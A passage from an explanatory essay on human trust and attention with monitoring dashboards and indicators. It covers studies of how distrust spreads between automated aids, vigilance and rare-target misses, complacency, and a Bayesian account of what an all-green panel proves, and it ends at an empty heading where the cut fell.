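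With only two gauges, however, one bad aid makes up half the panel, so it is unsurprising if people doubt the whole panel. Rice and Geels therefore ran a version with four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also removed the tracking task and made the bad aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread, and according to Winter, Rice and Reid in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, it did so even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability.

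Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with aids that were either 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still fitted a largely system-wide strategy.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, increased the number of gauges to eight and used a larger sample. In the conditions with an unreliable aid, that aid was right 70 per cent of the time and the other seven were always right. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did, as Tunstall and colleagues also found with eight gauges. The two papers share two of their three authors and may well report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent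 confirmations.

That caution applies to the whole series. Stephen Rice was an author of every gauge experiment, and the participants in the main ones came from one university. Later work by other researchers gives some support. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, had people monitor two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The unreliable drone was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time and erred through either false alarms or misses. When it was right only 60 per cent of the time, people trusted and used a perfect drone less.

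The spread of distrust also has drawbacks. Lopez and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded more slowly to reliable subsystems, performed worse with them and spent more time verifying them. Verifying a perfect aid is wasted effort in the laboratory, but nobody using a real panel knows that the other lights are perfect, and an extra check may be the only way to find one that is green when it shouldn't be.

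### Passengers and drivers

Surveys have found a similar effect in people who had no experience of the devices they were judging. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped and the pilot explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Respondents then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

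Rice and colleagues repeated this survey with 94 Americans and gave another 120 a story about a rental car. The car's low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, and respondents rated the light along with the cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

| Survey | Respondents | Variation in people's average ratings explained by the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, Europe | 98 | 9% |
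| Flight, United States | 94 | 37% |
| Rental car, United States | 120 | 33% |

The last column gives the effect size (partial eta squared). The American effects are very large by the usual standards, but these averages include the device that failed. The fall in trust also varied widely between devices in the American surveys, presumably because trust in the failed device fell most. The 37 and 33 per cent therefore overstate how far distrust spread to the other devices. In the European survey, the overall effect was smaller but more even across devices, and most of the other devices lost nearly as much trust as the masks.

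Rice and colleagues also tested a dozen or more possible predictors of who is most prone to this, including age, income and fear of flying. The only one that mattered was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21 per cent of the variation in how much trust people lost in the working devices on the flight, and 18 per cent for those in the car. They suggest that the spread of distrust may be more emotional than cognitive.

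The evidence for that is thin. Each person read only one version of the story, so nobody's trust was measured both before and after a failure. The researchers calculated each person's loss of trust by comparing their ratings with the average of the group that read about no failure. Someone who distrusts machines in general would therefore appear to have lost a lot of trust, and might well also report strong feelings about machines that fail.

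All three surveys asked people about an imaginary failure. They show how readily people who distrust a fuel light come to distrust the brakes too, but a passenger can't act on that distrust or learn from further readings.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

The main evidence against distrust spreading from one indicator to others comes from people with far more experience. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots, with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, supervised four drones at a time from an immersive cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios, four of which included a faulty drone.

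Mator and Piper described the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the team was still collecting data. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the problem within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario the pilot chose one of the four drones to attack a valuable target, so the researchers had a measure of behaviour as well as ratings.

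The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, though it did demand more mental effort than the others.

Dolan presents the result as a benefit of expertise, and it may be, since experienced pilots have spent years with equipment in which one part fails and the rest keep working. But the pilots' situation also differed from that of the students in the gauge experiments. The pilots could watch the drone fall behind, whereas the students had only the aid's output to go on and perhaps some feedback afterwards. A controller made sure the pilots knew which drone was at fault. The error was also brief and corrected itself, a milder failing than being wrong in three cases out of ten. Any of these differences could have kept distrust from spreading, even among students.

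Thirteen people is also a very small sample for showing that an effect is absent. A simple comparison of 13 people's ratings under two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference, about 0.85 standard deviations, but would usually miss a small one. The repeated scenarios add some precision, but the study could still have missed a moderate spread of distrust. Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needs replication with other groups and in other fields.

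Students in a laboratory and pilots in a simulator also differ in how long they have known their equipment. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies of trust in several automated components ran over multiple days. All three, including two by Lee and Moray, found that people's trust was specific to each component. In most other studies, participants had about an hour with the system. Distrust may therefore spread most among people who are new to a panel and fade as they become familiar with each light, but no study seems to have followed the same people long enough to test this.

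Workload may also explain why one unreliable indicator lowers trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues note that studies finding system-wide trust often gave people a difficult main task, a second task or a time limit. A busy person may have no attention to spare for tracking how reliable each indicator is. If so, even an experienced operator could judge all the indicators as a group during a busy shift.

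### When suspicion is reasonable

The researchers mostly treat the spread of distrust as a bias. In the gauge experiments it was one, because the other aids were perfect and some participants had accurate information about their reliability. Most people who look at a dashboard have no guarantee that the other lights are reliable, so one light's failure can be evidence about the rest.

Suppose a team inherits a panel and doesn't know how well anyone has maintained it. There is a 90 per cent chance that the panel is good, in which case each light gives a correct reading 99 per cent of the time. Otherwise the panel is poor, and each light is right 80 per cent of the time. Before checking anything, the team should expect a light's reliability to be

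0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97

The team now checks one light and finds it wrong. A light on a good panel would be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a light on a poor panel 20 per cent of the time. The probability that the panel is good therefore falls to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.31

The expected reliability of any other light on the panel is now

0.31 × 0.99 + 0.69 × 0.80 = 0.86

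The team is right to trust the other lights less, even though nobody has touched them, because the failure was evidence about the quality of maintenance, which all the lights share. Lights can also share a supplier, a data feed or the person who set their limits. The team has even more reason for suspicion if a single fault could affect several indicators at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If the lights had nothing in common, one failure would not be evidence about the others, and component-specific trust would be correct.

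This makes the passengers in the survey seem less foolish. The same airline maintains both the masks and the landing gear, so a passenger who knows only that one safety system has failed may reasonably wonder about the others, though Winter and colleagues call that connection somewhat illogical. Doubting the seat video screen is harder to defend, but its reliability matters so little that passengers have little reason to rate it carefully.

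Reasonable suspicion should also fade as the other indicators prove correct. If the team in the example checks a second light 20 times and finds it right every time, the probability that the panel is good rises from 31 per cent to about 97 per cent. In experiments with feedback on every trial, participants had plenty of chances to learn that the perfect aids were perfect, so distrust that persisted there is harder to justify. On a dashboard, distrust could persist because hardly anyone checks a green light and records that it was right.

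### Remembering the failure and forgetting the successes

Suppose the team checks 100 lights and finds exactly one wrong. A good panel would have about one wrong light in 100, and a poor one about 20, so this result is overwhelming evidence that the panel is good. It raises the expected reliability of a light from 0.97 to 0.99.

An operator who remembers the wrong light but forgets the 99 correct ones reasons as if he had made a single check and it had failed, so his estimate drops to 0.86. The next table compares his estimate with the one based on all the checks, for different numbers of lights, each checked once.

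| Lights checked | Chance that a good panel shows at least one wrong light | Correct estimate after exactly one wrong light | Estimate from the failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

After one round of checks, this operator has a 10 per cent chance of trusting a good ten-light panel too little. With 200 equally good lights, the chance is 87 per cent, because he has more opportunities to see one fail.

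A wrong light is much more memorable to operators than 99 correct ones because it interrupts their work, sets off an investigation, and may come up at the next team meeting. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of this imbalance in their experiment, where a wrong recommendation lowered trust by more than a right one raised it.

An operator could make the opposite mistake by counting every quiet day as a success for every light. A green light that nobody has checked may be a false green, so only checked readings should count. The 99 successes in the example are evidence because the team verified them.

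### Whether a larger panel makes it worse

The gauge experiments used panels of two, four and eight indicators, but they don't show whether distrust spreads further on a bigger panel, because they differed in more than size. The experiments with two and four gauges differed in whether participants had a second task, and in whether the bad aid missed faults or raised false alarms. The reliability of the aids and the amount of information also varied. Distrust spread to some extent at every size, which shows only that the effect doesn't depend on having two gauges.

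The share of bad indicators also changed, from half the panel to a quarter and then an eighth. This matters because the two explanations for the spread make opposite predictions about panel size. If one indicator is right 70 per cent of the time and the rest are perfect, the panel's average is 85 per cent with two indicators, 92.5 per cent with four, about 96 per cent with eight and 99.85 per cent with 200. Someone who judges every indicator by the panel's average would therefore trust a good indicator more as the team added other good ones. If the share of bad indicators stayed constant, the size of the panel would not affect their trust.

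Someone who remembers mainly failures would trust each light less as the panel grew, even if the new lights were as reliable as the old ones. The claim that more indicators mean less confidence in each depends on people tending to remember mainly failures, because system-wide trust alone isn't enough to establish it.

A direct test would give different groups panels of, say, 4, 16 and 64 indicators, with the same task, the same share of unreliable indicators and the same number of readings from each indicator. A second version would keep the total number of readings the same for every group, because people with larger panels would otherwise see more failures. No published experiment appears to have used either design.

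*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) is the closest study. Participants directed a simulated swarm of 256 robots as it searched for targets. One minute into each trial, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 3.67 out of 5 when 5 per cent had failed and 3.09 when half had, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pandemic cut the study short at 23 usable participants, which Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge was too few. In an earlier experiment, Capiola and colleagues found that people who only watched recordings were less willing to rely on swarms with more failed robots.

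These studies varied the share of failed units and kept the number of units fixed, but a test of panel size would need to do the reverse. A swarm also acts as one body, so it makes sense to judge it as a whole, whereas it often doesn't make sense to judge a database light by a disk light.

### Distrust at second hand

People can also lose trust in an indicator they have never used. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs, some of friends and some of strangers, on a simulated threat-detection task with two drones of varying reliability. Over 15 sessions, participants rated drones they had experienced directly and others they had experienced only indirectly. Trust in the drones passed between teammates in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but the amount of trust in the drones they passed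 on did not differ significantly.

One person can't test every light, so it often makes sense to learn from a colleague. But the colleague may pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it. A new member of the shop's team who hears "that panel is always wrong" can't tell that the complaint was about three lights out of 200. If strangers pass on trust about as readily as friends, a note left by someone on the previous shift might have the same effect.

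### Designs that keep trust specific

Making indicators easier to tell apart has had disappointing results, though it should help if distrust spreads because people can't distinguish them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kluck and colleagues gave people four drones to work with. Half the participants had drones that looked alike, and the rest had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups. Presumably, participants in the second group saw the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone.

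In the fighter-pilot study, the researchers gave some of the drones different names, "SNAKE" and "LION", and suggested that the two types had different capabilities. This made no noticeable difference either, but distrust had hardly spread among the pilots anyway, so the names had little to prevent.

Showing people how each indicator has performed seems a more direct remedy. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied people supervising several autonomous agents. Lopez and colleagues report that participants received feedback on every agent's performance. Participants then no longer trusted all the agents equally, but one unreliable agent still lowered trust in the reliable ones. In terms of the earlier formula, the feedback seems to have reduced *w*, but not to zero, and the four-gauge experiments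 had much the same result.

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials, but over the next 48 the living room's automation failed 40 per cent of the time. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

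| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the three working rooms rose. They still count this as system-wide trust, because the ratings changed although the rooms' performance didn't. But distrust didn't spread in either group, so the experiment can't show that separate voices would stop it.

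The ratings may have risen because the living room's failures made the other rooms look good by comparison. The students may also have been slow to form an opinion, since they used the automation on only about a third of the first 12 trials and so had tried each room's roughly four times. That would explain the low ratings at the start, but not why only the students with one voice changed their minds. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often people used the automation.

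Training is the other obvious remedy. Rice and colleagues recommend telling operators that distrust tends to spread and teaching them which systems depend on each other. This fits the good-panel example, where how suspicious an operator should be depends on what the lights share. They did not test the training, and the four-gauge participants who knew each aid's reliability still treated the aids as a group, so an explanation alone may not be enough.

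The feedback experiments suggest showing a short record beside each light on a dashboard, such as how many of its last 20 alerts were real. The shop's team would have to investigate each alert and note the result. It would also need to check some of the green lights, because a record of alerts alone would not reveal problems that occurred while a light stayed green.

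## How attention is divided among many indicators that rarely change

A person can look closely at only one or two indicators at once, so checking many of them takes time. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders worked out how often someone watching several dials would need to look at each one. Dials that change faster need more frequent checks, so a light that has been green for a year should get very little attention.

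### How often a dial needs a look

The faster a pointer moves, the sooner the last reading goes out of date. The signal's bandwidth, *W*, is the fastest rate at which it swings up and down, in cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, an observer must look at least 2*W* times a second to reconstruct the pointer's whole movement from separate glances.

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out a measure of workload that follows from this rule. If each look takes *D* seconds, a dial uses up this share of the watcher's time:

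2 × *W* × *D*

Each dial on a panel takes a share of the operator's time, and if the shares add up to more than 1, nobody can keep up. Before adding a dial, a designer can check whether enough time is left for it.

If each dial takes at least 20 seconds to complete a swing (so *W* is 0.05) and each look takes half a second, the watcher needs to look at each dial every ten seconds. That takes 5 per cent of the watcher's time per dial, so one person can watch 20 dials. With 40 dials, the same person can look at each one only every 20 seconds, and a pointer can complete a whole swing between looks.

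Hardly anyone watches a software dashboard full time. Someone on the online shop's team who looks at the panel for 1 per cent of each hour has 36 seconds, enough for 72 half-second looks. With ten lights, they see each one about every eight minutes, but with 200 the gap grows to nearly three hours, even if they are just as conscientious.

Senders and colleagues also treated the dials as a queue. If two need attention at once, one has to wait, and the observer may miss what happens on it in the meantime. They noted that even a motionless dial needs an occasional look, because people gradually forget what it showed.

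The simple rule fits a dashboard imperfectly, because most people who watch instruments only want to know whether a reading is within its limits. Senders and colleagues therefore also worked out versions in which the watcher should look again sooner if the last reading was closer to its limit. They meant the theory for people working near full capacity and set aside underloaded operators, whom they considered harder to analyse and, for many practical purposes, less important. Someone with 200 green lights and other work to do is usually underloaded in monitoring the panel.

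### What people look at

Senders tested the rule on only ten students. The five who watched four dials came close to following it, but the five who watched six did not. The second group looked at the slow dials more often than the rule required and at the fast ones less often.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed its limit. The results closely matched those of Senders's second group. A straight line describes them well:

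looks per second = 0.2 + 0.6 × *W*

The table uses that line to compare what the students did with the 2*W* rule.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Seconds between looks, by the rule | Seconds between looks, in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (slowest dial) | 17 | 4.6 |
| 0.12 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.48 (fastest dial) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The rule requires 2.4 looks a second across all six dials, and the students managed about 1.9. They may have needed fewer than the rule requires, because a person who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks.

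The students looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as the rule requires, yet they caught only 31 per cent of its crossings, compared with 47 per cent or more on each of the others. Slowness may not be the only reason. A key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, and scores for individual dials ranged from 16 to 66 per cent, which suggests that they depended heavily on the particular video.

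Position also affected how often the students looked at a dial. When the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, they looked at the slowest dial about every eight seconds. In the layout that required the most eye movement, the slowest dial was in the middle, and they looked at it every four seconds. They tended to avoid long eye movements, so an indicator at the edge of a big panel gets less attention both because it rarely changes and because it is far from the others.

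Eisma and colleagues found that the students reacted to what the pointers were doing, whereas Senders's rule assumes that people learn how fast each dial moves and schedule their looks accordingly. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also drew their eyes. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) then had 33 people do a similar task with their peripheral vision blocked in half the trials. Without peripheral vision, they no longer spread their attention effectively over the dials.

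A panel of status lights lacks these cues. People watch a pointer more closely as it nears its limit, but a light stays the same green until it turns red. A failed instrument may give no cue at all. The gauge at Buncefield stuck just when the supervisors most needed to look at it. On a dashboard with several pages, most indicators are off the screen, so no one can see them change.

### Missing what rarely happens

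Attention also fades over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for the Royal Air Force to find out why its radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step each second and reporting the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each later half-hour.

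A double step is over in a second, but most dashboard lights stay red until the condition clears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between vigilance experiments and X-ray screening, where the image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. On a dashboard, the loss of vigilance matters most for brief events, such as a light that turns red for only ten seconds.

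People are also bad at finding rare things that stay in view. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when one display in 100 did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

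The miss rate can be much higher for even rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). The game is closer to a real panel than most experiments are, because its targets varied in how rare they were. But the rarest items may also have been unfamiliar to the players or harder to see.

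Some of these misses are accidental responses. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people got used to answering "absent" quickly, and they missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct an answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

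*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Shifts were bigger in smaller studies, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People watching dashboards rarely get that feedback, and Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for such settings.

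Boredom could explain much of why people miss rare signals. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether they had been thinking about the search. One group had a target in 10 per cent of trials and the other in 50 per cent. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. This surprising result needs replication, because it comes from one online study that relied on people's reports about their own thoughts. If it is replicated, urging people to be more suspicious will help less than giving them shorter monitoring shifts or automating the monitoring.

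Other remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and his colleagues, of which only one worked. In that one, they mixed in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, although rarity still affected their searches more than reward did.

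The targets in these experiments were hard to see, but a red tile on a green panel is usually easy to see, except for people with red-green colour blindness. The rare-target effect is therefore a bigger problem for a wall of graphs, where somebody has to decide whether a small bump matters, than for a panel of lights. But a false green looks just like a correct one, so the only way to find it is to check lights that appear to be fine.

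### When an indicator has been right for too long

False alarms make people trust an indicator too little, but people can also trust an indicator too much when it causes no trouble. Researchers define complacency as checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system detected and corrected engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which participants then had to notice and correct themselves. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 per cent of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the engine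 gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures.

So the participants were able to detect the failures, but they attended to other tasks while the system seemed steady. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found the same pattern in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency appears when other work competes for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. Seeing automation fail helps somewhat. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees see an aid make mistakes during practice. These trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong, but still not completely.

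Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who checks a very reliable gauge as often as they should will still miss some failures, because those failures happen between checks. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often a well-informed person would look, and then show that the participants looked less often. This is a good objection, and it also means it would be unfair to call the shop's team complacent just for rarely checking a light that has never been wrong in five years, since checking it rarely makes sense.

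A team may not know whether an indicator has ever been wrong. The right number of checks depends on how often the indicator shows a false green, which the team can learn only by checking.

People can therefore make both mistakes on the same panel, discounting the lights that raise false alarms and no longer checking the ones that never do. A manager may still feel more confident seeing 200 green lights than ten, because they give the impression of 200 recent checks, even though nobody has verified any of them for months. None of these complacency experiments varied the number of indicators, so the claim that bigger panels produce more complacency is only an inference, though a plausible one because people have much less time for each light.

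### Panels that stay dark

If people can't watch 200 green lights, a designer can leave the indicators unlit when everything is normal. On the overhead panel of an Airbus, most of the lights are out when every system is in its normal state for flight, so a pilot who sees one lit knows that something needs attention or isn't in its usual setting. Nuclear engineers call this idea a dark board, meaning that none of the alarm tiles in the control room should be lit at normal full power.

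A dark panel removes the need to scan, because one lit tile stands out from across the room, even in peripheral vision. Eisma and colleagues found that people pick up much of their information through peripheral vision. A dark panel also avoids giving the impression that someone has checked everything.

A panel may be dark because all is well, because its power has failed, or because nobody ever connected it. A green lamp at least shows that the lamp has power. A green tile on a web dashboard is weaker evidence, because a frozen page can keep showing green for hours. Aircraft and control rooms have a test button that lights every lamp, but it tests only the lamps and their wiring, so it won't detect a dead sensor. To tell a healthy system from a dead display, operators need a regular sign that the panel is still receiving data, such as a heartbeat signal.

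A dark panel also lacks the early warning that a moving pointer provides. A pressure gauge can show a slow drift all morning, whereas a dark tile stays dark until the pressure crosses the limit. People are also less likely to notice a missing tile on a dark panel than on a green one.

Dark panels work only if they are usually dark. The shop has false alarms on 87 per cent of days, so its panel would stay completely dark on only 13 per cent. The team would first have to review its alarms and limits. In nuclear plants, limits that make sense at full power can also light many tiles during a shutdown when nothing is wrong.

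A dark board is good at drawing attention to a first fault, but it is much less useful in a serious accident, which can light so many tiles at once that none stands out. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

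### One light for many

A summary light turns red if any indicator beneath it is red. Airliners have a version called the master caution, a light in front of each pilot that directs them to a more detailed panel. The shop could put one tile on the wall for all 200 lights. In Senders's terms, this saves a lot of attention, since the team can look at one tile 72 times an hour instead of each of 200 tiles once every three hours.

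A summary gives people less to check, but it doesn't improve the evidence. The shop's summary would be falsely red on the same 87 per cent of days. If the database light misses one database fault in ten, the summary will miss the same faults unless another light happens to be red at the time. People may still trust the summary more than the lights it depends on, because it appears to cover everything.

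The team could set the summary to turn red only when at least two lights are red. But if false alarms are independent, the summary would still be falsely red on about 60 per cent of days, and it would now miss most faults that affect only one light.

A summary can also hide a second fault behind the first. If a minor warning has kept the tile red since Monday, the tile looks no different when the payment service fails on Wednesday. Aircraft designers deal with this by letting the pilot cancel the master caution light, so that a new fault can turn it on again. On a web dashboard, a count of red lights would also reveal a new fault, since a change from one to two is at least visible.

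Missing data is harder to handle in a summary than in a single light. A third colour for "unknown" is more accurate than green or red, but a summary of 200 lights may show that colour nearly all the time, and the team could learn to ignore it too.

### Showing what users notice

A third approach is to monitor the service customers receive instead of the parts that produce it. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by engineers at Google, recommends that alerts that interrupt people mostly concern symptoms users notice, such as errors and slow responses. For the shop, the indicator might be the share of customers who get a confirmation within five seconds of pressing "pay".

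A single indicator of whether customers can complete a purchase can reveal faults in the database, the payment service and the network, as well as many faults nobody anticipated. It also measures what people care about more directly than a "payments" light that stays green while the server declines every card. It doesn't turn red when a server fails and a spare takes over, so nobody is woken for a problem that customers can't see.

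Robust Perception, a consultancy that works with the monitoring software Prometheus, gives similar advice. It describes a dashboard that grew, much as the shop's panel did, to about 600 graphs. It recommends an overview page with only a few combined measures, such as request rate, errors and response time, and separate pages for the details. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a tested result, though it fits the experimental findings on attention.

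Combined measures can hide a complete failure that affects only some customers. If one bank's cards account for 2 per cent of an online shop's orders and all of them fail, the overall success rate falls by only two points. Customers who can't reach the website at all don't appear in its error rate, because their attempts never arrive. The shop would have to notice a drop in orders, which is hard when business is slow. If it normally gets five orders an hour at night, there is about an 8 per cent chance of getting none in half an hour even when everything works, so an alarm set to go off after half an hour without orders would often be false.

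Symptoms also appear late. A disk that is filling up causes no trouble until it is full, and if the spare database fails, customers notice nothing until the main one fails too. The shop still needs indicators for individual parts to catch faults like these, and *Site Reliability Engineering* likewise recommends some alerts for problems that are about to happen.

When something breaks, the symptom shows that customers can't pay but may not show why, so the team checks the other indicators to find the cause. If nobody looks at those indicators at any other time, the team will find out during the outage which ones stopped working months ago.

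## What an all-green panel proves

Suppose somebody on the shop's team checks the panel, and all 200 lights are green. This is usually good evidence that the shop is working. But if one fault could turn every light green, 200 green lights can be weaker evidence than ten.

### Lights that err separately

An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two chances, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is.

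Suppose a system is healthy 90 per cent of the time, so the odds that it is healthy are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at the panel. A light is green 95 per cent of the time when the system is healthy and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, because many faults don't affect the part that a particular light monitors. The likelihood ratio of a green light is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. One green light raises the odds to about 14 to 1, a probability of 93.4 per cent.

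If the lights err independently of each other, every further green light multiplies the odds by the same amount:

odds of health after *n* green lights = 9 × (0.95 / 0.60)^*n*

Ten green lights give odds of about 890 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent, and fifty give odds of more than 80 billion to 1. A dashboard should not make anyone that confident, so the formula must leave something out.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same rule in logarithms, where each independent report adds its own amount of evidence. Counting the reports is enough only if they are all equally accurate. A light that rarely shows a false green should count for more than one that often does. A light wired permanently to green has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence, no matter how many like it a team installs.

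The formula also assumes that every light is evidence about the same question, but many of the shop's lights monitor different things. A green disk light is very weak evidence about the payment service. Suppose instead that each light monitors its own condition, which is abnormal one day in 1,000, and that it has a 1 per cent false alarm rate and misses one fault in ten. If the lights and conditions are independent, ten green lights leave a 99.9 per cent chance that all ten conditions are normal, and 200 green lights leave a 98 per cent chance that all 200 are. Confidence that everything is normal is lower on the larger panel only because "everything" covers more conditions, and the database light is as believable as it was before.

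### One fault behind every light

A common-cause failure disables or falsifies several indicators at once. On a dashboard, it could be a frozen data feed, a page that has stopped refreshing, or a mistake in a rule that somebody copied to every light. If the fault turns all the lights green whatever the state of the system, 100 green lights contain no more information than one.

A frozen feed that leaves every light green may be very unlikely. But if lights for healthy systems sometimes show red, 100 of them are also unlikely to all be green at once. As the panel grows, a working feed becomes less and less likely to show all green, while the chance of a frozen feed stays the same.

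*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models how this affects confidence by adding a hidden failure state to an ordinary probability calculation. The failure is rare, but it changes how likely each observation is, so a long run of identical results can make it the best explanation.

They illustrate it with an imaginary Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that could equally well have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30 per cent of the time. It is therefore positive for 70 per cent of ordinary British pots and 30 per cent of ordinary Italian ones. However, 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, half of them in each country, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time. After *n* positive results and no negative ones, the probability that the pot is British is

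(0.495 × 0.7^*n* + 0.005 × 0.9^*n*) / (0.495 × 0.7^*n* + 0.495 × 0.3^*n* + 0.01 × 0.9^*n*)

The next table works this out for different numbers of tests.

| Tests, all positive | British, if no pots are contaminated | British, if 1% are contaminated | Chance that this pot is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 4% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% | 20% |
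| 20 | over 99.99% | 62% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 51% | 97% |

Confidence that the pot is British is highest after five positive results. It then falls because an uncontaminated British pot has about a 3 per cent chance of testing positive ten times in a row, while a contaminated pot has a 35 per cent chance. By the thirtieth positive result, the pot is almost certainly contaminated, so the results provide almost no evidence of where it came from.

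Gunn and colleagues then applied the model to police line-ups, assuming that half of suspects are guilty. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. If the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, the witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt.

If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 per cent with ten. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

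### A frozen feed

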